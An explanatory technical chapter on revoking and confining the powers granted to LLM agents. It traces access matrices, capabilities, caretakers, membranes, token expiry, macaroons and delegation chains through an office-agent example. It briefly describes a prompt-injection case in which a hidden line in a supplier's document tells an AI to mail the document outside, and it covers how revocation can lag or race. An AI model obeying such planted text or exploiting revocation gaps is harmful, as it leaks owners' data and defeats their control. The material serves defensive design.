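# Revoking and confining an AI agent's powers once they have been granted

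## What does it mean to give an agent a power and take it back?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which files, devices and services. Revocation means ending access that someone granted earlier. Confinement means running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Both problems date from the 1960s and early 1970s, when many users began to share one large computer and run programs written by strangers. They have returned with LLM agents, which are large language models connected to tools that let them act. Such an agent may read a company's files, send mail in an employee's name and change code, often with nobody watching each step.

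### The access matrix and two ways to store it

The usual starting point is the access matrix, a table that Lampson described in *Protection* (1971). Each row represents a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column represents an object, such as a file or another process. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object, such as read it or write to it. The matrix describes who may do what at one moment, and Lampson added rules for changing it.

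In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns file 1 and has given "read" access to domains 2 and 3. Domain 2's entry also has a copy flag, which lets domain 2 copy its "read" right into another domain's row. Domain 3's entry has no flag, so domain 3 can only use the right itself. Lampson argued that without the flag, nothing would stop a half-tested program from "wantonly giving away access to objects".

Lampson's basic rules let one domain take rights back from another, by deleting entries from that domain's row, only if it had "control" over the whole domain. He considered it unresolved whether a file's owner should be able to remove other domains' rights to the file. Most systems of the time allowed this, and Lampson supplied an optional rule for it, with an exception for domains whose access someone had marked as "protected".

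In practice, almost every cell of the matrix is empty, so systems store it in pieces. A system that stores it by column keeps an access list with each object, recording who may use the object and how. A system that stores it by row gives each program a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it in stated ways. Saltzer and Schroeder, in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, credit the capability system to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, whose design appeared in 1966. The tutorial likens capabilities to tickets. A guard who works from tickets admits whoever holds one, while a guard who works from a list checks the visitor's name.

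In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a user named Doe gives a user named Smith a capability to read a file, then realises that the file holds confidential information. Smith may have stored the capability anywhere and may have given copies to people Doe has never heard of. In a basic capability system, Doe cannot disable those copies. Doe can destroy the file, but that also cuts off everyone who should keep access. To find out who can currently read the file, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies.

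With an access list, Doe deletes Smith's name and Smith's next attempt to use the file fails. References to the file can circulate freely, because they are useless to anyone not on the list. However, the machine must check the list on every use. It can save time by storing the results of earlier checks, but then changes to the list don't affect programs whose approval is already stored. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that when a user is halfway through working with the file, letting that user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting access at once may badly disrupt the work.

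Capabilities can be revoked, as access lists can. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) counts the belief that capabilities are irrevocable among three common misconceptions. An owner can hand out a capability for a small intermediary, later known as a caretaker, and revoke access by switching the intermediary off. Another of the three myths is that the two designs are equivalent. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise the objection to this myth, which is that both designs can represent the same static access matrix, but the matrix changes differently under each. This difference matters for revocation because revoking a power changes the matrix.

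### Permission and authority

The matrix also leaves out the effects a program can cause through others that act for it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro call what a program may do directly under the current access rules its permission, and every effect it can cause, directly or through others, its authority.

Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) illustrates the gap with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a system's password file. Bob does not, but may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends into the file, then Bob has authority to write to it. If a third program, Carol, may send messages only to Bob, and Bob forwards them to Alice, then Carol's text ends up in the file too.

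The file's access list names only Alice, so the administrator has no entry to delete for Bob or Carol. To stop Carol, the administrator has to cut the link from Carol to Bob or the link from Bob to Alice, or change how one of the programs in between behaves. Removing Alice's permission would also work, but it would prevent Alice's intended use of the file.

It is easy to look up whether Carol has permission now, but Miller classes the answer as unsafe to rely on because it misses the indirect routes. Working out in advance exactly what Carol will eventually be able to cause is intractable, since it depends on what all the programs along the way will do. An analyst can instead assume the worst of every program and follow the links, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how some of the programs behave lets the analyst rule out more of the maybes. If the program in Alice's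 position is an LLM agent, its behavior is hard to know in advance because it depends on text the agent has not read yet.

### Passing on less than one holds

Delegation is passing some or all of one's access to another program, agent or person. Attenuation is delegating less than one holds, so that access can only shrink with each step in a chain of delegations. The capabilities that Saltzer and Schroeder describe mark read and write access separately, so a program that has both may give another program a read-only version.

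Attenuation serves the principle of least privilege, which the same tutorial made famous. Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro remark that nobody has settled whether this means least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different. The example of Alice, Bob and Carol shows the difference, because Carol's permissions are already minimal.

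Two Unix commands that copy a file show what least privilege requires in practice. In the first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives the two file names as plain text and has to open the files itself. The user could have typed any names, so `cp` must run with access to every file the user can reach. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes `cat` two open connections, one for reading and one for writing, which are all it needs. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with the user's full access, but Miller and Shapiro point out that a system could remove all access beyond those two connections and the command would still work.

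Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because of the account it runs under. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. In another of Miller and Shapiro's examples, ambient authority lets a solitaire game read the player's mail without breaking any rule of the operating system. It also makes possible the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own access for someone who lacks it. Access-list systems make it easiest to remove a name. However, according to Colyer's (2016) blog summary, *Capability Myths Demolished*, the 2003 paper concludes that these systems cannot delegate a minimal set of rights to a newly started program, whereas capability systems can.

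### The reference monitor

Rules in a matrix have no effect unless something enforces them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, called this enforcer the reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every access before it takes effect. The report considered malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could write and run programs, so keeping outsiders off the computer would not stop them.

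Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security machinery, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise there is no basis for saying that it works in every case.

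The study measured Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, against this list. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor made the monitor too large to analyse completely, because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Several successful penetration exercises had already shown that the system was open to tampering. Anderson added that after a failed attack, testers could say only that the state of the system's security was unknown.

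### What an LLM agent consists of

The model at the centre of an LLM agent only takes in text (or images) and produces text. Some of that text proposes an action, such as opening a file. A surrounding program reads the proposal, carries it out, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this program a harness and lists its parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, judges that the surrounding system matters as much as the model in many applications.

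It arguably matters more for access control. The tools are functions that the harness can call, and the credentials that make them work, such as passwords and keys, usually sit with the harness or the services behind it. A reference monitor therefore fits naturally between the model's proposal and its execution. But the monitor fails Anderson's second requirement if the model can get around it, for example through a tool that runs arbitrary commands on a machine where the credentials are stored in a file.

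Agents differ from the programs of 1972 in two further ways. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes with approval Anthropic's definition that agents "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", while in a workflow the developer fixes the pattern beforehand. An owner can therefore list an agent's permissions in advance but not the actions it will take. Agents also have memory, which includes the running text of the current task and often notes or files that persist from one task to the next. Either can hold material that the agent read before losing access to it.

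Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. For example, a supplier might hide a line in a document instructing any AI system that processes the document to mail it to an outside address. The attack is possible because the model receives the owner's instructions and the supplier's document as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

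Most online services recognise an agent by a token, a piece of data that it sends with each request. A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy. A key-bound token also requires proof of holding a secret key, typically a fresh signature on each request, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Bearer tokens look like capabilities, but they are not kept separate from ordinary data, as capabilities were in early designs. In the hardware that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, an extra bit on every word of memory enforced this separation, so a program could move a capability but could not make one by writing out the right digits. Miller likewise says that data gives only information, not access. A bearer token is data that does give access, so an agent that can see one can write it into an email, a log or a comment, and each copy works as well as the original. Key binding restores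 part of the separation, as long as the agent cannot read the key.

### An office agent whose task the owner cancels

One example will run through the chapters that follow. An employee, the owner, asks an office agent to summarise a confidential contract. For this and its other duties the agent may read the contract, send mail and comment on a code repository, some of whose readers have no business seeing the contract. The agent writes the summary and hands the formatting to a helper agent, which gets access to the summary and nothing else. The matrix looks like this:

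| | Contract | Summary | Mail | Code repository | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent | read | read, write, delegate | send | comment | send requests |
| Helper agent | none | read, write | none | none | send replies |

The delegation is properly attenuated, since it gives the helper less power than the office agent has. But if the office agent mails out whatever the helper returns, the helper has authority to send mail, even if its row in the table doesn't list that permission.

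When the owner cancels the task, the entries in the office agent's row must be removed, along with the helper's access to the summary. The owner never granted the helper that access and may not know about it. Withdrawing a grant and every other grant that depended on it is called cascading revocation. It has to apply to remembered permission checks, copied tokens and any action already under way.

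Deleting the "read" entry for the contract does not remove the text from the office agent's memory, or the substance of it from the summary, which the helper has already read. To keep the information from spreading, the owner would also have to close every sink, meaning every place to which an agent can send data. Mail and the code repository are both sinks, and the information can get out through either one if it is left open. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over what happens to information after it is read "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who shows income records to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote in 1975 that few computer systems could do this and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

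Revocation and confinement can each succeed while the other fails. If an owner revokes access to the contract within a second but leaves the agent its mail, the agent can still email out whatever it has already read. If the owner closes every sink but forgets to remove the "read" entry, the agent can't send the contents anywhere, but it can go on reading a contract it no longer has any reason to see.

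## How can a power be withdrawn after it has been passed on?

A basic capability system keeps no list of who can use what, so an owner who has given away a capability has no entry to delete. In the University of California, Berkeley doctoral thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) examined the obvious remedies and found that each one fails or does too much.

The thesis starts with a program A that has given a program B a capability for an object X. If A later trusts B less and sends a weaker capability to replace the first, A has to assume that B will keep both, so B's rights can grow but never shrink.

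To withdraw a capability it has passed to B, A could search B's memory for copies. But B might move them during the search, so A would first have to stop B from running, and some copies may already have reached programs that A doesn't control. The system could instead forbid copying, as Lampson's rules do when a right has no copy flag. Redell thought this made the capability "virtually useless", because B could not even pass it to a program that B calls.

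The system could also let X's owner cancel every capability for X at once. This works, but it doesn't let the owner withdraw access selectively. Suppose A has given capabilities for X to both B and C, and each of them has given one to D. Withdrawing B's access should disable the capability that D got from B and leave the other alone. But D's two capabilities are identical, so the system can't distinguish the one that came from B.

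### Redell's indirect reference

In Redell's solution, A keeps the real capability and gives B a reference to a place where A has stored a copy of it. In the first version, that place is a tiny piece of memory called a link. When B uses the reference, the system follows it to the capability inside the link and carries out the request without showing B that capability. A can weaken or erase the contents of the link at any time, which weakens or disables every copy of B's reference.

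B can set up a link for D in the same way, which produces a chain. The system allows D only the rights present at every link, so either A or B can cut D off without having to know where the copies went.

In his final design, Redell built this into the base of the operating system and arranged the capabilities for each object in a family tree. A program can make a plain copy of a capability, which shares the original's place in the tree, or a child, which sits below the original. Revoking rights at one place removes them from everything below. This cascading revocation would withdraw the helper's access to the summary along with the office agent's.

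Redell conceded that the grantor must decide whether to make a capability revocable when handing it over. Redell recommended making it revocable whenever there is any doubt about the recipient, since the doubts that lead someone to restrict a capability are also reasons to be able to take it back. Redell argued in the thesis that the system would run fast enough, but had not built it and so could not measure its speed.

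### The caretaker

Programmers can get a similar effect without changing the operating system, by placing a caretaker between an object and its users. Redell described it as a "standard escape hatch" that most protection systems already allowed, and Miller and Shapiro later named a simplified form of it after Redell. In pseudocode:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true

    forwarder(request):
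        if not enabled: refuse
        return target(request)

    switch_off():
        enabled = false

    return forwarder, switch_off
```

The grantor calls `make_caretaker`, which returns two references, `forwarder` and `switch_off`. The grantor gives `forwarder` to the recipient and keeps `switch_off`. The forwarder behaves like the real object, `target`, as long as `enabled` is true. The recipient never holds a reference to `target`, so it can only pass on the forwarder, and switching that off ends access for everyone who has a copy.

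Suppose the owner in the running example creates an empty document for the summary, puts a caretaker in front of it and gives the office agent the forwarder. The office agent then puts a second caretaker in front of that forwarder and gives the helper the new one. When the formatting is done, the office agent can switch off the second caretaker and keep its own access to the document. If the owner cancels the whole task, the owner switches off the first caretaker. The helper's requests still pass through the second caretaker, but the first blocks them, so the owner does not need to know that the helper exists.

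Redell also described a way to make the helper's access end automatically. When one program calls another, it can mark some of the capabilities it passes as revocable, and the system withdraws them as soon as the called program returns. The helper would lose access to the summary when it returned the formatted text, even if the office agent failed to switch that access off.

A caretaker adds an extra call to every request, and Redell pointed out that when the object is just a piece of memory, this call may take far more work than the access itself. The recipient may also have to address the caretaker differently from the real object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro note that the method depends on the caretaker being able to forward any message without knowing in advance what kind it is. If a single caretaker serves several recipients with different rights, it has to tell them apart and so duplicates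 the system's access control. Giving each recipient a separate caretaker avoids this.

### Closing the gap with a membrane

Switching off the caretaker does not revoke references the helper has already received through it, because the caretaker passes results back unchanged. Suppose the helper requests the summary document's table of payment dates, and the call returns a direct reference to the table as a separate object. When the owner switches off the caretaker, the helper can no longer reach the document, but it can still edit the payment dates.

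A membrane closes this gap by putting a forwarder around every reference that crosses it, in either direction, and connecting all of these forwarders to one switch:

```
make_membrane(target):
    enabled = true

    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        define forwarder(request, arguments):
            if not enabled: refuse
            result = x(request, wrap(each argument))
            return wrap(result)
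        return forwarder

    switch_off():
        enabled = false

    return wrap(target), switch_off
```

The helper now receives a wrapped table. If the table returns a reference to one of its rows, the helper receives a wrapped row. A single call to `switch_off` disables all three. The membrane also wraps anything the helper sends in. For instance, the helper might supply a reference to an object that should receive updates. If the document could use that reference directly, it could send the helper an unwrapped reference that `switch_off` would not disable.

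Plain data crosses the membrane unwrapped, because a number or a sentence can't be switched off. This matters a great deal for an LLM agent. If the summary contains a password, or a web link that works for anyone who has it, the membrane treats it as ordinary text. The helper can keep using either one after the switch is off, because neither use passes through the membrane.

### How kernels revoke

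An operating system's kernel, the core that controls the hardware, can revoke access in ways that ordinary programs can't, because it manages the capabilities. Kernel designers have to decide whether the kernel should do the work of revocation all at once, when someone revokes a capability, or a little at a time, whenever someone uses one.

Redell's design checks whether a capability is still valid each time it is used. All copies of a revocable capability point to a single shared entry, so changing that entry revokes them all, but each use requires following a chain of entries. To save time, the design keeps recently used results in fast hardware. Revocation must also clear the stored results for that object, or they would continue to allow access. The entries also take up memory. Redell estimated that a malicious program creating one every millisecond could fill a table of a million words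 within minutes, and proposed charging entries to each user's account.

seL4, a small kernel designed for high-security systems, does the work when someone revokes. It stores all capabilities in memory that only the kernel can change, and links each one to the capability it came from. These links form a derivation tree. To revoke, the kernel walks through the tree and deletes every descendant of the chosen capability. Using a capability involves no extra steps, but revoking takes longer the more copies there are, so the kernel can pause partway through to deal with urgent work. For most kinds of object, seL4 tracks only one generation, which means that a copy of a copy counts as another child of the original. An owner holding the original could cut off the office agent and the helper together. The office agent could not use the tree to cut off only the helper, as it could in Redell's design.

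Version numbers are the simplest method. The object and each capability for it carry the same number, and the system refuses any capability whose number doesn't match. Changing the object's number disables every existing capability in one step, however many copies there are. Redell described an early form of this, in which an owner changes the object's identifier and receives a new capability for it. The drawback is that everyone else needs a new capability too. If the owner changed the contract's number to stop the office agent, a lawyer reading the contract would also lose access. The numbers must never repeat, or an old capability could start working again, but Redell calculated that 48-bit identifiers would last about a century even if the system used a new one every 10 microseconds.

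CHERI, a set of extensions to computer processors, replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities that the hardware protects. A program may scatter these throughout its memory, and no tree links them, so when the program frees a block of memory, the system has to search for old references to it. *Capability Revocation and Indirection* (cpatulea, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes a description of this as "sweeping the process address space to invalidate capabilities". Hidden tags show which pieces of memory contain capabilities, and the sweep clears the tag of any that point to the freed block. Old references may still work until the sweep finishes, so the system doesn't reuse the block before then. One sweep can deal with many freed blocks, which reduces the work per block.

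| Method | Time to revoke | Extra cost of each use | Extra memory | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redell's shared entries | One change, plus clearing stored results | Following a chain, unless the result is stored | One entry per revocable grant | The grant and everything below it |
| Derivation tree (seL4) | Grows with the number of copies | None | Links stored with each capability | Everything derived from the chosen capability |
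| Version number | One change | One comparison | A number in the object and in each capability | Every existing capability for the object |
| Memory sweep (CHERI) | Grows with the amount of memory searched | Little or none | Tags, plus freed memory held back | Every reference to the freed memory |

CHERI also has "local" capabilities, which a program can keep only in certain places, such as the stack (the memory that holds the working data of calls in progress). *Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation using Uninitialized Capabilities* (Georges, Guéneau and colleagues) describes these as a restricted form of revocation with low overhead. They suit access that should end when a call returns. However, ensuring that no copy survives can require clearing large parts of the stack, which adds back much of the overhead.

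### The claim that capability systems cannot revoke

Despite Redell's thesis, the belief that capabilities cannot be revoked persisted. Miller and Shapiro quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which described capabilities as a model where "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and Shapiro wrote that they knew of nobody making this claim who had identified a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

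Miller, Yee and Shapiro acknowledge that the claim is partly true. In the systems they discuss, once a program holds a capability, no other program can remove it. If Alice gives Bob a forwarder to Carol and later switches it off, Bob still has the forwarder and it still accepts his messages, but it no longer passes them to Carol.

Miller and Shapiro trace the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. Bob had authority over Carol through the forwarder, and Alice ended it. An analyst who looks only at permissions finds nothing Alice could have revoked, because Bob never had permission to use Carol directly.

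This seems to me to describe correctly what Alice can achieve, but only if she used a forwarder from the start.

In a capability system, someone who hands out a direct reference cannot take it back unless the kernel tracks which capabilities were derived from which. The seL4 kernel does this, and its revoke operation deletes the derived capabilities themselves.

Forwarders also make it harder to find out who has access. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of every program with permission to use the compromised object. Miller and Shapiro note that this list would omit Bob, who uses the object through a forwarder. They treat this as a fault in the list, but an owner who needs a quick answer would still have to trace every forwarder to its users.

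In a 2015 post to a cryptography mailing list, Peter Gutmann was sceptical of *Capability Myths Demolished* as a whole. Gutmann argued that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth, whether or not the solutions work in practice. The post's opening doesn't single out revocation, but it is fair to ask whether caretakers and membranes work as their designers intended.

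### What proofs and model checkers have found

Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) proved properties of both patterns in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* and checked every step with the proof assistant Coq. The proofs apply to a small programming language in which several parts of a program can run at the same time. They cover trusted code linked with any untrusted code, provided the trusted code hands over only references that are safe to share.

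For the caretaker, they proved that untrusted code can use the protected object only while a condition chosen by the trusted code holds. In their example, the condition is that a memory cell contains an even number. The trusted code switches the caretaker off, writes 1 into the cell, changes it back to 0 and switches the caretaker on again, so the untrusted code can never see the 1. For the membrane, they proved that untrusted code never gets hold of the private memory locations behind it. The membrane they verified has no off switch, so this result does not cover revocation.

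Murray tested a membrane with an off switch in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*. The study used CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side, and a model checker, a tool that searches every possible sequence of events in a small model. Murray modelled each pattern in two settings, one where only one object is active at a time, as in a single-threaded programming language, and one where all objects run concurrently, like the processes in an operating system.

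A plain membrane kept its references in under both settings. The revocable membrane worked in the first and failed in the second, where the tool found this sequence:

1. Alice sends a request through the membrane.
2. The membrane checks the switch and finds it on.
3. Alice calls the revoker, which turns the switch off and reports that it has finished.
4. The membrane, having already made its check, forwards the request to Bob.

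The request goes through after revocation is supposedly complete. Another pattern, which seals a reference in a box that only a matching unsealer can open, did worse. In the concurrent setting, Alice could obtain the contents without ever having the box. Murray's models are small and leave out the creation of new objects, but a single valid counterexample is enough to show a design is unsafe.

In *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, Stefan and Mitchell built a separate model with a different checker and found the same weaknesses. They also wrote working attacks on the revocable forwarder and the sealed box in a subset of E, a capability-based programming language, and then designed repairs that passed their checks.

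Redell's 1974 thesis anticipated this kind of race. It recommends that a program lock the object before checking access and keep the lock until the operation ends. The caretaker that Swasey and colleagues verified does the same, with one lock covering both the check and the call. The off switch needs that lock too, so it has to wait for any call in progress. If the helper has started a ten-minute operation, the owner may have to wait up to ten minutes for the revocation, and if the operation never ends, the revocation never happens. Without the lock, the switch responds at once, but a request that has already passed the check may still go through.

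### How far could a right have spread?

A grantor who always used forwarders can withdraw a right without finding the copies. Anyone who handed out direct references, or who is assessing the possible damage, has to determine which programs could have obtained the right before it was withdrawn.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a system as an access matrix with a set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys programs and objects. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before.

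The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and each command carries out one step of its program. The commands add the right in question only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right appears could therefore predict whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

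This result shows that some sets of rules make the question undecidable, and such rules are easy to write. Miller and Shapiro warn that people often misread it as meaning that the question can never be decided. Researchers have proved that the question is decidable for at least three protection systems.

The take-grant model is a well-known case where the answer is also quick to compute. It draws the system as a graph, with programs and objects as points and rights as arrows between them. Only four rules can change the graph:

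- A program with the "take" right over another may copy any right the other has.
- A program with the "grant" right over another may give it any right of its own.
- A program may create a new point, with any rights over it.
- A program may remove its own rights over another point.

Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that deciding whether a right can spread takes time proportional to the size of the graph. In the simplest case, every point is an active program, and one program can obtain another's right exactly when a path of take and grant arrows connects them. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because two cooperating programs can create a new point and use it to exchange rights.

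In the running example, the office agent can grant rights to the helper, so under the model the helper could obtain "read" access to the contract. The model assumes that every program will cooperate in spreading rights, and it can't express a rule that the office agent may delegate only the summary. An analysis of this kind also has to allow for a caretaker handing over the object it protects. A finding that access is possible therefore only gives the owner a list of programs to investigate.

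### What revocation leaves in place

Under Redell's definition, revoking some of a capability's rights after giving it away should leave the recipient with the same rights as if the giver had weakened the capability before passing it on. The definition covers only the rights, since revocation cannot undo what the recipient did with the capability in the meantime.

If the helper typed a wrong payment date into the summary, it stays there after the owner switches off the helper's access. The owner can restore an earlier version of the document, but only if someone kept one. An email that the office agent has sent stays in the recipient's mailbox. The owner can delete a comment from the code repository, but people who have already read it may remember it.

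Revocation also leaves both agents with whatever they have already read, which they can still send out through any open sink.

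## Why can revocation come late or go wrong across many services?

Redell's shared entries and seL4's derivation tree work because one kernel handles every request. The office agent's requests go to separate services that store the contract, send the mail and host the code repository, and these services may belong to different companies. When the owner cancels the task, the revocation has to reach each service, and any service it has not reached will keep accepting the agent's token.

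Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service to gain access. The program often also receives a longer-lived refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two styles of access token. A self-contained token carries all the information a service needs to decide whether to accept it, so the service can check it without contacting the authorization server. A handle only points to a record at the authorization server, so the service has to check with that server every time. The server can revoke a handle by changing its record, but this has no effect on a self-contained token because the service never looks at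 the record. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) calls revoking a token that services check purely offline "extremely hard or even impossible".

### How late a revocation can arrive

The usual compromise is to make self-contained tokens expire quickly and have the agent refresh them. Revocation then means refusing the next refresh, and the current token keeps working until it expires. The most calls an agent can make after revocation is its call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes two calls a second with a 300-second token can make up to 600, or an average of 300 if the revocation falls at a random moment in the token's life.

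Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that designers chose these lifetimes with people in mind. During a 60-second delay, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while a program making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Some designs for agents accept much longer delays. The first version of *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and recording who delegated to whom, has no revocation checking and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent making two calls a second can make 7,200 calls in an hour.

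A ten-second token would cut the 600 calls to 20. But the agent would have to refresh its token six times a minute, and an authorization server outage longer than ten seconds would stop every agent that depended on that server.

With a revocation list, the authority publishes the identifiers of cancelled tokens and each service downloads the list at intervals. Services can still check tokens offline between downloads. If a download fails, the service must either trust an old list or refuse everyone.

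Online lookup removes most of the delay. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), a service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with whether the token is active. If the service stores the reply, a revoked token keeps working until the stored reply expires. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn storage off, though this increases network traffic and server load. Without storage, every call also depends on the authorization server being reachable.

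The authority can instead push a notice to services as soon as someone revokes a token. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, describes its Shared Signals Framework in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) as a way to do this in near-real time. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes acting on such events earlier, so that a security alert about one agent can restrict the agents working for it before anyone revokes their credentials. To push notices, the authority must know whom to notify and decide what to do when a recipient is offline. Parakhin points out that if the authority waits for every recipient to confirm, one offline recipient can hold up the whole revocation.

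The table compares these methods for an agent making two calls a second, with illustrative intervals.

| Method | Longest delay | Calls after revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry, 300-second token | 300 seconds | 600 | One refresh every five minutes |
| Revocation list, downloaded every minute | 60 seconds | 120 | Regular downloads by every service |
| Online lookup, reply stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | A network trip every 30 seconds |
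| Online lookup on every call | Calls already past the check | Usually none or one | A network trip per call, and no access during an outage |
| Pushed notice that takes one second | One second, if it arrives | 2 | A record of whom to notify, and a fallback for missed notices |

### Limiting the number of calls

A credential can also run out after a fixed number of calls. The OpenID Foundation recommends this for fast agents, and Parakhin shows that an agent with a budget of n calls can make at most n after revocation, however fast it works. A revoked agent that uses up its budget has to ask the authority for a new one, and the authority refuses.

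Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 calls when its token lasted 60 ticks, 2,400 when it checked its status every 23 ticks, 500 when a pushed notice took five ticks to arrive, and 50 when it had a budget of 50 calls. These figures match the formulas exactly, as expected for a simulated agent that calls at a constant rate.

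The advantage disappeared in a second simulation, which had ten slower agents and a delegation chain three levels deep. Pushed notices allowed about 15 calls on average, expiry 30, the budget 32 and periodic checks 35. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. In a third simulation, where unusual behavior triggered the revocation automatically, periodic checks allowed about 11 calls and pushed notices 108, so no ranking of the methods held in all three simulations.

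More calls need a trip to the authority when the budget is smaller. Parakhin estimates 2% with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of 10. The limit applies to each credential, so ten agents with budgets of 50 could make 500 calls between them. If several services accept the same credential, they also have to share a counter, which brings back the online lookup. A budget also doesn't limit the harm each call can do, and a single call is enough to mail out a contract. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could save its remaining calls for the most damaging actions.

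### Macaroons

A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key cannot produce the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Each code serves as the key for the next:

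```
s0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "document = summary")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 15:05")
```

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code. Suppose the office agent holds the version ending in s1. It can compute s2 and give the helper a macaroon that expires at 15:05, without contacting the document store. The helper would need s1 to remove the time limit, and it can't derive s1 from s2. The document store has the root key, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the result with the macaroon's last code and check that each caveat holds.

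Caveats can also require a fresh proof from another service, which makes macaroons useful for revocation. The owner could add a caveat requiring proof from a task service that the task is still active, with each proof valid for ten seconds. When the owner cancels the task, the task service stops issuing proofs. Every macaroon derived from the owner's carries the same caveat, so the office agent and the helper both lose access within ten seconds, even if the macaroon itself lasts for weeks. At two calls a second, each could make at most 20 more calls in that time.

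As with a caretaker, the owner has to arrange this before handing over access. The task service also has to stay reachable, because an outage longer than ten seconds looks the same as a cancellation. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that in the HMAC version, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. The office agent would therefore need separate macaroons for the contract, the mail and the code repository, each with its own caveat about the task.

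### Why the delay grows along a chain

Suppose each agent issues the next agent's token and renews it every 300 seconds, and services check only the token in front of them. The owner revokes the office agent's access just after the office agent has renewed its own token. In the worst case:

1. The office agent's token works until 300 seconds after the revocation.
2. Just before then, the office agent renews the helper's token, which works until almost 600 seconds.
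3. Just before that one expires, the helper renews the token of a third agent, which works until almost 900 seconds.

With k tokens in the chain, the delay approaches k × 300 seconds. The third agent could make almost 1,800 calls after the revocation, even though no token lasted more than 300 seconds.

A system can fix this by requiring that no token outlast the one it came from. All three tokens then expire within the first 300 seconds. Macaroons enforce this rule automatically, because a derived macaroon keeps every earlier time limit. But an agent far down the chain may receive a token with only a few seconds left, and each renewal at the top must be passed down the whole chain.

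Subramanian and Sengupta describe another remedy, in which each token names its parent and the service checks every ancestor before acting. An owner can then cut off any branch of the chain at once, but each call takes longer as the chain gets deeper. The OpenID Foundation calls revocation in systems of offline tokens "largely unsolved" because there is no clear and immediate way to extend it to tokens that agents have already delegated further.

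### The "new enemy" problem

A short delay in revocation matters more if a document changes in the meantime, because the agent could then read something it couldn't have read before. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's central system for access lists, which serves Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. The system holds more than two trillion entries and keeps copies of them in more than 30 places around the world, and a copy may be a few seconds out of date.

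In one example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new contents. A server that checks Bob's request against an old copy of the list can let him read text written after his removal. In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents take their access rules from the folder, so a server that registers the move but not Bob's removal will show him the new documents. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. In the running example, the owner might remove the office agent from the contract's list and tell a lawyer that it is safe to add the settlement figure.

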